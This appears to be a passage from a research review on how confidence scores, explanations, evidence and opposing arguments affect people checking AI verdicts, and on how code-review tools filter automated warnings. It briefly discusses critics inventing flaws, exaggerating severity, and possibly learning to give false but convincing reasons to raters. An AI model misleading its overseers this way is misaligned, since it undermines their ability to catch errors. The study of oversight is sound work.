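| Evidence, reasoning, verdict | 69.8% | No clear change from no assistance |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict, confidence | No clear change from no assistance | 70.0% (lower) |

The raters now did about as well without help as the evidence group had done before. Evidence no longer helped them, and they scored four percentage points lower when they saw the full report with a confidence score. A plausible explanation is that the quotations had saved inexperienced raters from searching for evidence, which they later learned to do well themselves.

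Practice may not explain all of the improvement. The study compared rounds and did not follow individuals, so the better raters may have been more likely to return. Either way, a display that helps new raters can become useless or harmful with a more skilled group, and a developer who tested it only once would not notice.

This round was also a fairer test of the confidence score. The raters judged sentences from the full set, so they would have seen both high and low scores, and a low score should have stood out as a warning. On the low-scoring sentences, they still did worse with the full report than with no assistance. This doesn't show that the score caused the worse performance, since the report also contained reasoning and a verdict, but the score evidently didn't prevent it.

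### How much assistance added to routing

Between the two rounds, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw quoted evidence, to take a majority vote on each sentence. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3%, the study's best result, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for routing to unassisted raters.

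The difference of two percentage points between assisted and unassisted raters amounts to about 38 sentences. It was statistically significant, but the unassisted votes came from the first experiment, when the raters had less practice. In the later round, where both groups were experienced, combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Much of the apparent benefit of evidence may therefore have come from practice. With the full report and a score, combined accuracy was 88.9%, so the display could still reduce accuracy. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably inflates all the combined figures a little.

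Routing may not work as well on other tasks. It needs a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong, and people who do better than the AI on the low-scoring items. In another project led by Jain, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing with GPT-5-mini on a range of questions, including ones that required specialist knowledge, reading long texts or detecting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and the best combination of AI and people 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the three sets about deception, the confidence scores were no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

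Xu and colleagues also tested showing raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. As with the fuller fact-checking reports, most of the benefit came on questions the AI got right, where raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. It rose by 5.3 points on the others, a gain that could be due to chance. Raters also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

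### Confidence scores and better decisions

An earlier experiment isolated the effect of the score more cleanly. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers predicted whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more, chosen so that the AI's confidence was spread evenly from 50% to 100%.

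Workers first made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half also saw a statement of how many times out of ten the AI was correct on similar people. In another variation, half of the workers had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction.

When workers couldn't see the AI's confidence scores, they switched to its prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Seeing the scores made them switch much more often when confidence was above 80% and, it seems, slightly less often when it was below 60%. The scores had the same effect when workers couldn't see the prediction itself. Designers would hope for this pattern, but the scores didn't make the final decisions more accurate.

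Zhang and colleagues explain that when the AI was confident, the workers mostly agreed with it already, so the extra trust changed few answers. When the AI was unsure, the cases were hard for people too. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so relying on their own judgment didn't help. A confidence score can improve decisions only if the person knows something useful that the AI doesn't.

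In the fact-checking study, raters could have corrected some of the AI's mistakes. The figures for unassisted raters imply that a typical rater would have disagreed with the AI on about 42% of the 280 sentences and been right in 58% of those disagreements. Seeing the full report with a score still did not improve raters' accuracy. One difference from Zhang and colleagues' study is that their workers answered before seeing anything from the AI, while the fact-checkers could read the AI's report first. Nobody has tested whether asking the fact-checkers for a first judgment would have made the scores more useful.

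People also respond to scores that carry no information. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each, with an AI's verdict and percentage certainty, and asked them to either use the verdict or do more research. The researchers had selected the claims so that the AI was right equally often with high and low certainty. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. This preference could only mislead them in the experiment, but it would help in ordinary use if verdicts with higher scores were more often correct.

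The participants could also open the two documents behind each verdict, and they were better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They followed 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They said they had relied on the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and on the certainty score in 31.0%. Written explanations made no difference to how often participants followed the AI, but 55–57% of those who had explanations opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Every group had access to the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents improved decisions. It does suggest that raters who have an explanation to read may not go on to read the evidence.

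The study also shows how hard such a number can be to interpret. One verdict called a claim about windmills false "with 31% certainty". The number came from a measure of how evenly the model had divided its probability between "true" and "false". If it were read as the probability that the verdict was right, the claim would more likely be true. Jain and colleagues' percentages, which began at 50%, were easier to read as the chance of being right.

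Calibrating confidence scores is not enough to make people act on them. Scores are calibrated if, for example, verdicts with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan, and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor event or approve the loan. Calibration alone did not bring these decisions closer to the displayed probabilities.

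What did help was a correction for the way people perceive probabilities. Nizri and colleagues took it from prospect theory, an account of decision-making in psychology and economics, which represents the perceived value of a stated probability p as:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, the value the researchers used for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. They therefore displayed higher numbers for high probabilities, so that the perceived value would match the true one. People's decisions then followed the forecasts more closely, although people did not say they trusted the system more. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions. Raising the confidence shown beside a verdict would be risky in rating, because the fact-checking results show that people can already follow a wrong verdict too readily.

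Results elsewhere are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved reliance. People agreed with the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow some of its mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that stated confidence affects whether people believe an answer, but that the accuracy they have observed has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. Zhang and colleagues' workers could observe accuracy because they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, but people who rate new AI output usually never find out.

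Confidence scores from different systems are even harder to use together. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams alongside 16 AI systems built by different developers. The players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two of the systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The players had already chosen nitrogen and kept that answer.

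When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence score to decide between them worked little better than chance. Agreement from one of the systems could also mislead the players. If it repeated their own wrong answer, they failed to take up a correct answer from the other system 64.5% of the time. The teams improved with practice, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Unlike the fact-checkers, they could choose which AI systems to work with and watch how each one performed. Every group saw the scores, so Gor and colleagues' results don't show whether the teams would have done better with only the answers and explanations.

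## Explanations and arguments for both sides

In the fact-checking experiment with ten groups, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Other studies help explain when a reason lets people test an AI's claim and when it only makes the claim more convincing. Some also gave people arguments for both sides.

### What a reason adds to a flag

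The argument for giving reasons is that raters can check them. A rater who gets a flag without a reason and finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the flag is false or they missed the flaw. A reason gives the rater a specific question to check, such as whether Prague lies on the Danube. If the reason makes no sense, the rater can dismiss the flag. Reasons also help with flaws that are hard to find but easy to understand once explained. A contractor might never have thought of a folder called "/safedir2", yet could follow CriticGPT's explanation of the security hole.

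The argument for showing raters bare flags, without reasons, is that a language model can write a fluent reason for almost any claim, so a reason is weak evidence that a flag is right. A bare flag is quick to read and leaves the rater to work out what, if anything, is wrong. A rater who then finds a flaw has confirmed the flag independently, while one who read the reason first may only have been persuaded by it. Training a critic on raters' preferences could make this worse by rewarding false reasons that raters believe.

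Showing raters the reason behind a critique helps if checking the reason takes less work than finding the flaw unaided, and if false reasons usually fail the check. If raters can judge a reason only by how convincing it sounds, they may be better off without it.

Suppose a critic wrongly objects to the statement that the Danube rises in the Black Forest. The table shows this mistaken objection in four forms.

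| Form | What the rater sees | What the rater can verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare flag | "Black Forest" marked as a possible error | Where the Danube rises, by looking it up |
| With a reason | "The Danube rises in the Alps, which supply much of its water." | The river's source, but also the true and irrelevant point about its water |
| With a quotation | The same reason, with a quoted sentence: "The Inn, a major tributary of the Danube, rises in the Swiss Alps." | That the quotation is genuine, and that it describes a different river |
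| With a counterargument | The same reason, followed by: "The Danube begins where the Breg and the Brigach meet, and both rise in the Black Forest." | Where these two streams rise and meet |

The reason is misleading because part of it is true. A rater who looks up the Danube's water supply will find that much of it comes from the Alps, and may take this as support for the flag. The quotation makes it easier to see that the evidence doesn't establish the conclusion. The counterargument states the facts that settle the question, but they only help a rater who looks them up or already knows them.

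Counterarguments can also do harm when the flag is correct. If the critic flags Prague, the counterargument might falsely claim that Prague's river, the Vltava, is a tributary of the Danube. A rater who doesn't know that the Vltava flows into the Elbe might leave the error in place.

### Reasons added to an answer and a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had reported that explanations helped, but the AI was usually so accurate that it would have done better without the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

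Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each condition had around 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. People with AI help were more accurate than either the AI or unassisted people on all three tasks, but no form of explanation helped significantly more than the confidence score alone.

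Explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they got feedback after every item on whether they had been right.

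Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of written accounts, 138 people said they had used the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them for this. Participants rated explanations written by a person as more useful than the AI's own, but the human-written explanations did not make them significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing".

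They also tried explaining the two most likely answers, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. The low-confidence version made people less likely to go along with the AI's uncertain answers, but they still had to work out the right ones, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

### Passages, explanations and opposing arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared showing people reasons with showing them the evidence behind those reasons. Eighty online workers, 16 in each of five groups, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited the planet and Neptune has more than 13 moons", which is true.

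One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search system, and a third saw a ChatGPT explanation that was based on those paragraphs and included a verdict on the claim. A fourth saw a contrastive explanation, which consisted of one ChatGPT argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs and the single explanation together. The verdict in the single explanation was right for 78% of the claims.

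| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with the explanation (74%), and reading the explanation took less than half the time. But people given the explanation did worse than chance when ChatGPT was wrong. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so apparently nothing prompted them to look more closely.

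Showing people both the passages and the explanation didn't significantly improve their accuracy over showing either one alone. Where ChatGPT was wrong, people who had both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had only the passages. The difference could be due to chance in groups this small, but seeing the passages didn't cancel the effect of a wrong explanation.

When people who saw only the explanation overruled a wrong one, the most common reason was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself (40.7% of these cases). In one explanation, ChatGPT called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that supported the claim. Catching errors this way depends on the AI contradicting itself, which a more capable model might not do even when the reason it gives is wrong. People who also had the passages relied mostly on those instead.

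Opposing explanations removed most of the over-reliance but lowered accuracy where the single explanation would have been right. Many people chose the side that sounded stronger. For a claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, one explanation ranked him third in all-time wins and the other ranked him fifth, which was correct. People could see from the disagreement exactly what to look up, but they had no passages to check, and the invented ranking misled some of them.

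In 26.9% of the written accounts from this group, people said both sides had supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when told to, which gave the answer away. Newer models would probably give fewer such clues, so the benefit seen from opposing arguments in 2023 may not carry over to them.

A larger recent experiment found a better result for arguments on several sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the legal provision each post had broken. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short reason. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

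| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time where the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference where the AI was right could be due to chance. Where it was wrong, the arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close in meaning to the correct one. But the group that Sekwenz and colleagues gave arguments also received no recommendation, and removing the recommendation might have prevented much of the over-reliance even without the counterarguments.

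The two experiments imply very different advice about when to show a single explanation instead of opposing ones. Using the break-even calculation from the fact-checking section, a single explanation gives better accuracy once the AI is right more than 60% of the time on Si and colleagues' figures, but only above about 86% on Sekwenz and colleagues' figures. One likely cause is that ChatGPT had to argue equally for both answers in Si and colleagues' study, which hid the verdict it would have given. In Sekwenz and colleagues' study, the arguments still leaned towards the AI's wrong choice when it made an error. If they also leaned towards the right provision when the AI was correct, people could benefit from its judgment without seeing an explicit verdict.

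### Reasons that people can check on the spot

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared an AI's bare answer with the same kind of answer plus a reason. This is close to comparing bare and reasoned flags, although participants were solving problems and not judging critiques of someone else's work. On LSAT questions, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time, the reasons helped in both kinds of case:

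| What people saw | Followed the AI where it was right | Found the right answer where it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written reason | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written reason | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |

The expert-written reasons came from Bansal and colleagues' study and were at most two sentences long. They improved accuracy much less than the AI-written ones, which suggests that Bansal and colleagues might have found a benefit on the logic questions if the reasons had been better. But even with the AI-written reasons, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

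Visual puzzles produced a different result. In one experiment, 27 people chose the missing piece of a pattern, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, either as text or as a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, so a reader can check each step against the text. In a pattern puzzle, connecting a verbal description or a heatmap to the underlying rule may be almost as hard as solving the puzzle. If so, the explanation given for a code critique should help most when it refers to lines on the screen, and least when it depends on an unfamiliar library.

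Other research also supports giving people material they can check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large 2025 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. But people may not read the sources. In their fact-checking study, Warren and colleagues describe earlier work in which people opened a source only 22–28% of the time, and suggest that the sources may have helped more through their credibility than their contents. Quoting the relevant passage in the critique would at least let raters read it without opening the source.

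### Raters who expect the AI to be right

*Confirmation bias* tested a common situation in AI oversight, in which raters know that a model is usually but not always right. Recchia and colleagues first re-examined a more optimistic study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

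However, in 399 attempts at factual questions, people who answered correctly sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

A person who answers the questions they know and defers to a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. A model gets 30 of those 40 and 45 of the other 60 right, for a total of 75. If the person answers the 40 and defers on the rest, together they get 85. But if a better model gets all of those 40 and 50 of the other 60 right, the person adds nothing to its score of 90.

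The message counts don't prove this explanation, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear in the other part of Bowman and colleagues' study, where participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. They could seldom have known those answers themselves.

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 online participants four questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could question a ChatGPT model before choosing. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. The model's own answer was right for three of each participant's four questions.

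Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others were right 69% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model was right 75% of the time, more often than either group. Based on the published counts, participants overall were right about 82% of the time when the model was right and 38% of the time when it was wrong.

The arguments did improve accuracy where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming, but it fits their finding that participants who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. The average shift in this group would have taken someone from 50% to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% in the other group. This caution made the probabilities they gave less accurate overall, because when a model is right three times out of four, being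 confident in its answers usually improves accuracy.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched 48 similar questions online, spending around 20 minutes on each after reading GPT-4's answer and argument. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to help them check the argument. People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. The list didn't help when GPT-4 was wrong, and when GPT-4 was right, people with the list moved less towards its answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions on the list were likely to lead to useful research.

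One item shows how such a list can waste a rater's effort. Participants chose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in one word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Looking up that word could show which translation was right. But the list also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I", which was identical in both. Confirming that phrase would give no reason to prefer either translation, though it might make GPT-4's argument seem more trustworthy.

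Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in GPT-4's final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. This would be confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants' confidence in wrong answers rose even in the later part of the experiment, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus.

The experiment doesn't prove that confirmation bias was the cause. People may also have found misleading sources or misunderstood technical ones, and the main experiment had no group that did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Ten other people worked without AI help and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment and two scored close to chance, so the group is too small and varied to settle the question.

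Separate evidence suggests that raters' expectations matter. In the experiment on emissions figures, Beck and colleagues found that people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that hiding a model's answer may not remove this influence, because raters can often guess it. Bare flags don't avoid the problem either, because even without an argument, a rater who expects the AI to be right still starts out believing that the marked passage is probably wrong.

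## Ranking and filtering automated comments in code review

Before raters can weigh a reason or an argument, someone has to decide which flags to show them. Software companies faced this problem long before language models could write critiques. Their static analysis tools examine code without running it and warn of likely bugs, and at a large company they produce more warnings than engineers can read. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, who can miss a very important warning among trivial ones.

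### Three rules for six flags

Developers can select flags with a threshold, a cap, or a ranking by confidence times severity. In this invented example, a critic has raised six flags on a program that calculates drug doses, each with a severity from 1 to 10.

| Flag, in order of appearance | Confidence | Severity | Confidence × severity | Threshold of 70% | Cap: first three flags | Top three by confidence × severity |
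| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelled variable name | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | Shown | Shown | – |
| Tenfold overdose if the weight field is blank | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | – | Shown | Shown |
| Crash if the patient list is empty | 80% | 4 | 3.2 | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Outdated explanatory note | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | Shown | – | – |
| Birth dates copied into a log file | 60% | 6 | 3.6 | – | – | Shown |
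| Slow search | 75% | 2 | 1.5 | Shown | – | – |

The threshold doesn't account for severity, so it shows two trivial flags and drops the one about a possible overdose. The cap keeps the overdose flag only because that flaw comes early in the program. If the cap had selected the most confident flags, it would have kept those for the misspelling, the outdated note and the crash. All three rules select individual flags, while CriticGPT's length setting selects between whole critiques.

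Ranking by confidence times severity gives the most sensible list here, but the result depends on the severity scale. Suppose the critic rated severity only from 1 to 3 and gave the six flags 1, 3, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The overdose would then score 0.90 and the misspelling 0.95, so the misspelling would take third place and the overdose would drop off the list. Multiplying the two numbers makes sense only if a severity of 10 means ten times as much harm as a severity of 1.

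None of these rules asks whether a flag is worth the time it takes to read. Trębacz and colleagues include that cost in their aim for OpenAI's code reviewer, which is to report findings with a high net benefit:

net benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A flag is worth showing if the result is above zero. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest confidence at which that happens:

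minimum confidence = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose each point of severity stands for five minutes of saved work, checking a flag takes five minutes, and the trust lost to a false alarm counts as another five. The overdose flag would save 50 minutes, so it needs a confidence of 10 ÷ 55, or 18%, and its confidence of 30% is high enough. The misspelling flag would save five minutes, so it needs 100%, and even 95% is too low. This rule would show every flag except the misspelling and the outdated note.

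The formula describes what OpenAI wants from the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues give no figures for the costs, and they call their balance between precision and recall "an opinionated guess".

### Google's limit on unwanted warnings

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways Google tried to show engineers the warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs. None of them lasted. Starting in 2006, FindBugs ran every night and posted its warnings to a dashboard, but few engineers visited it. A small team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were therefore correct but not important enough to fix.

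Finally, the team posted warnings as comments in code review and let each developer filter them by the tool's confidence. Developers lost trust in the tool because it still showed them warnings they didn't want. Colleagues with different filters also saw different results for the same code.

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe the system that succeeded. Tricorder also posts warnings in code review, but everyone who works on a project sees the same ones. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" whenever a developer chooses not to act on it, even if it is correct. A nitpick therefore counts against a tool as much as a made-up bug does. Developers can click to mark a warning as not useful, ask the code's author to fix the problem, or apply an automatic fix. Google uses the clicks to calculate a rate for each analyser, a program that looks for particular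 kinds of problem:

not-useful rate = "not useful" clicks ÷ ("not useful" + "please fix" + "apply fix" clicks)

At 10%, the analyser goes on probation and its authors must show they are improving it. Above 25%, Google may switch it off. The 2018 article's first author says the 10% limit was chosen "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to keep developers satisfied. The rate across all of Tricorder was typically about 5% in late 2014.

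A limit like this is based on an analyser's average, so developers' clicks would count against an analyser that annoyed them every week, even if it found one disastrous bug a year. Google also stopped showing severity ratings and tried to show only important warnings. Once developers could no longer hide the minor ones, they began to report faults in the analysers. One report revealed that a C++ checker was also running on Objective-C files, whose developers had previously just hidden its results.

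Developers can also reject a correct warning because of its wording. One check flagged code that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported the warning as wrong, but it was correct every time. The reports stopped once the team rewrote the message to say that the function accepts only one kind of placeholder. If Google had looked only at the clicks, it would have counted these warnings as false positives.

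### Infer's warnings in a list and in code review

Facebook saw a much larger effect when it changed how engineers received warnings from Infer, a static analysis tool. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that Infer at first ran every night on the company's entire Android code. The team looked through the list of issues and assigned 20 to 30 to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. When Infer instead commented on code changes during review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported.

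Moving the warnings from a nightly list to review comments changed when and where they appeared, who received them and how relevant they were to that person's work. The analysis and its rate of false positives stayed the same, but the nightly list covered old code as well as new, while the review comments covered only problems that the current change had introduced. Facebook's developers explained that a warning about unrelated code forced them to drop one problem and recall the details of another. During review, they were already thinking about the code.

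Raters who judge AI answers already have the answer in front of them, so a list of critiques beside it would have most of the advantages of highlights. Infer's results support showing critiques while the rater is working on the item, but give little evidence about where on the screen to put them.

Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, comments directly on a code change only for very reliable kinds of warning. Less reliable warnings go to a security engineer on call, and the rest go on a master list that security engineers can search and filter. In six months, Zoncolan's checks on code changes stopped 211 severe issues, and the master list revealed another 122. Some of the 122 were probably old flaws that no review of new code would have covered. Distefano and colleagues accept more false positives for security bugs than for other bugs, because a missed security bug could do more harm.

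### AutoCommenter's separate thresholds

Google's AutoCommenter is closer to an AI critic, because it uses a language model to find places where code breaks the company's rules of good practice. The model predicts the location and the rule, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The developer sees a short summary of the rule with a link.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) reports that an initial threshold of 0.98, chosen to protect developers' trust, hid many correct comments. In a manual check of several hundred predictions, about 80% of those below the threshold were correct.

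The model also tended to give some rules higher scores whether or not it was right, so a single threshold kept letting through comments about the same few rules. Separate thresholds for each programming language didn't solve this, and the team eventually used past data to set one for each rule. A critic that comments on facts, tone and omissions might need a separate threshold for each for the same reason.

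AutoCommenter also hides comments on lines the author didn't change, because developers rarely act on them. This removed about 80% of the comments, leaving only 1.3% of changed files with any. The team then had the model generate four possible outputs for each file, which raised the share of files with comments to 3.9% and made the comments more varied.

Early users who gave feedback found only 54% of the comments useful. Fifteen other developers then rated about 370 of these comments without seeing the original feedback, and found 60% useful. Recurring problems included comments that linked to a whole page of advice without making clear which part applied, and comments that asked for a missing full stop. Leaving out 17 rules raised the two figures to 66% and 74%, partly because the researchers had used the same comments to choose which rules to leave out. After dropping five more rules and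 rewriting the summaries of the most common ones, they reached their target of 80%.

In July 2023, Google switched AutoCommenter on for a randomly chosen half of its developers. There was no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them, or how many rounds of comments they exchanged. Developers wrote code slightly faster. The experiment compared developers with and without the tool, so it can't show whether the thresholds were well chosen. The reported measures also concern speed, not the flaws left in the code.

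### Acceptance rates and missed flaws

| System | Comments shown | Share that led to a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infer, nightly run | Issues from the whole Android code, assigned by hand | Near 0% |
| Infer, code review | New issues in the current change | Over 70% |
| Infer, concurrency checks | Timing errors between parts of a program that run at once | About 50% |
| AutoCommenter | Comments on changed lines that pass the threshold for their rule | About 40% |
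| OpenAI's code reviewer | Findings from a model trained to favour precision | 52.7% |

The companies measured different things, so these percentages can't be used to rank the systems. Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared the first and final versions of the code and found that half the flagged problems had disappeared. They checked 40 of these cases by hand and judged that the author had fixed the problem in 80% of them, which gives the estimate of 40% (80% of half). Some authors might have made the same fix without the comment. Explicit feedback is even less complete, since only about 10% of AutoCommenter's review comments received any.

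Comments with a lower fix rate aren't necessarily less valuable. Facebook's developers fixed only half of the concurrency problems they were warned about, but they said they appreciated the warnings because such errors are hard to track down.

An acceptance rate, like the log in the first worked example, does not count flaws that developers never saw flagged. Suppose that all six flags on the drug-dose program are correct except the one about birth dates, and that developers fix every real problem they see. With the threshold, they would act on all four flags shown, an acceptance rate of 100%, but the overdose would remain in the program. With the ranking by confidence times severity, they would act on only two of the three flags shown but would fix the overdose. A company that chose its rule by acceptance rate would therefore choose the threshold.

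At OpenAI, the model that reviews code also writes much of it. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding system. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues use such figures to check whether the reviewer has become worse at judging its own model's code, and they see no sign of it so far. But if the reviewer overlooked half of the bugs in Codex's code, authors could still accept its remaining comments at the same rate. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measurement.

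Measuring missed flaws requires another source of information, such as Google's check of predictions below the AutoCommenter threshold. Facebook searches crash records, security reviews and reports from outsiders for bugs that its tools should have caught. It knew of about 11 that Zoncolan had missed, a count that leaves out any bugs nobody has found.

OpenAI tested how many known issues its reviewer could find, but those issues came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so the test left out flaws the earlier reviewer had missed. The company also says fewer changes now need a later bug fix, which comes closer to measuring missed flaws, but it gives no numbers. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

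### Made-up flaws, rejected designs and lost bugs

Three studies from 2026 measured how often AI critics and filters make mistakes. None tested human reviewers with the AI's comments, so they can't show how a filter would affect people's judgments.

A severity cutoff, which hides minor flags, would be especially useful if critics invented only minor flaws. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in five AI systems' reviews of 600 machine-learning papers. A language model judge checked each criticism against the paper. It classed about 3.6% of one system's criticisms and 16.2% of another's as made up. All the made-up criticisms were minor, so hiding minor criticisms would have removed them all.

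However, the same model judged both whether a criticism was valid and how severe it was. It may have been less likely to label a criticism as made up if it seemed serious, or more likely to rate one as minor if it seemed baseless. The paper describes rating severity only after discarding invalid criticisms, so it is unclear how the made-up ones got a rating. The model's severity ratings agreed only modestly with those of experts (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A filter in real use would have to rely on the critic's own ratings, and a critic that exaggerates, as CriticGPT sometimes did, could label a nonexistent problem as critical.

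Phan and colleagues also scored whether reviews put critical flaws before minor ones. The human reviewers and all five AI systems scored about 0.97 out of 1. This suggests that sorting by severity would add little, though the score is lenient. Under its formula, a review with two critical and two minor flaws would score 0.83 in the worst order and about 0.92 on average in random order.

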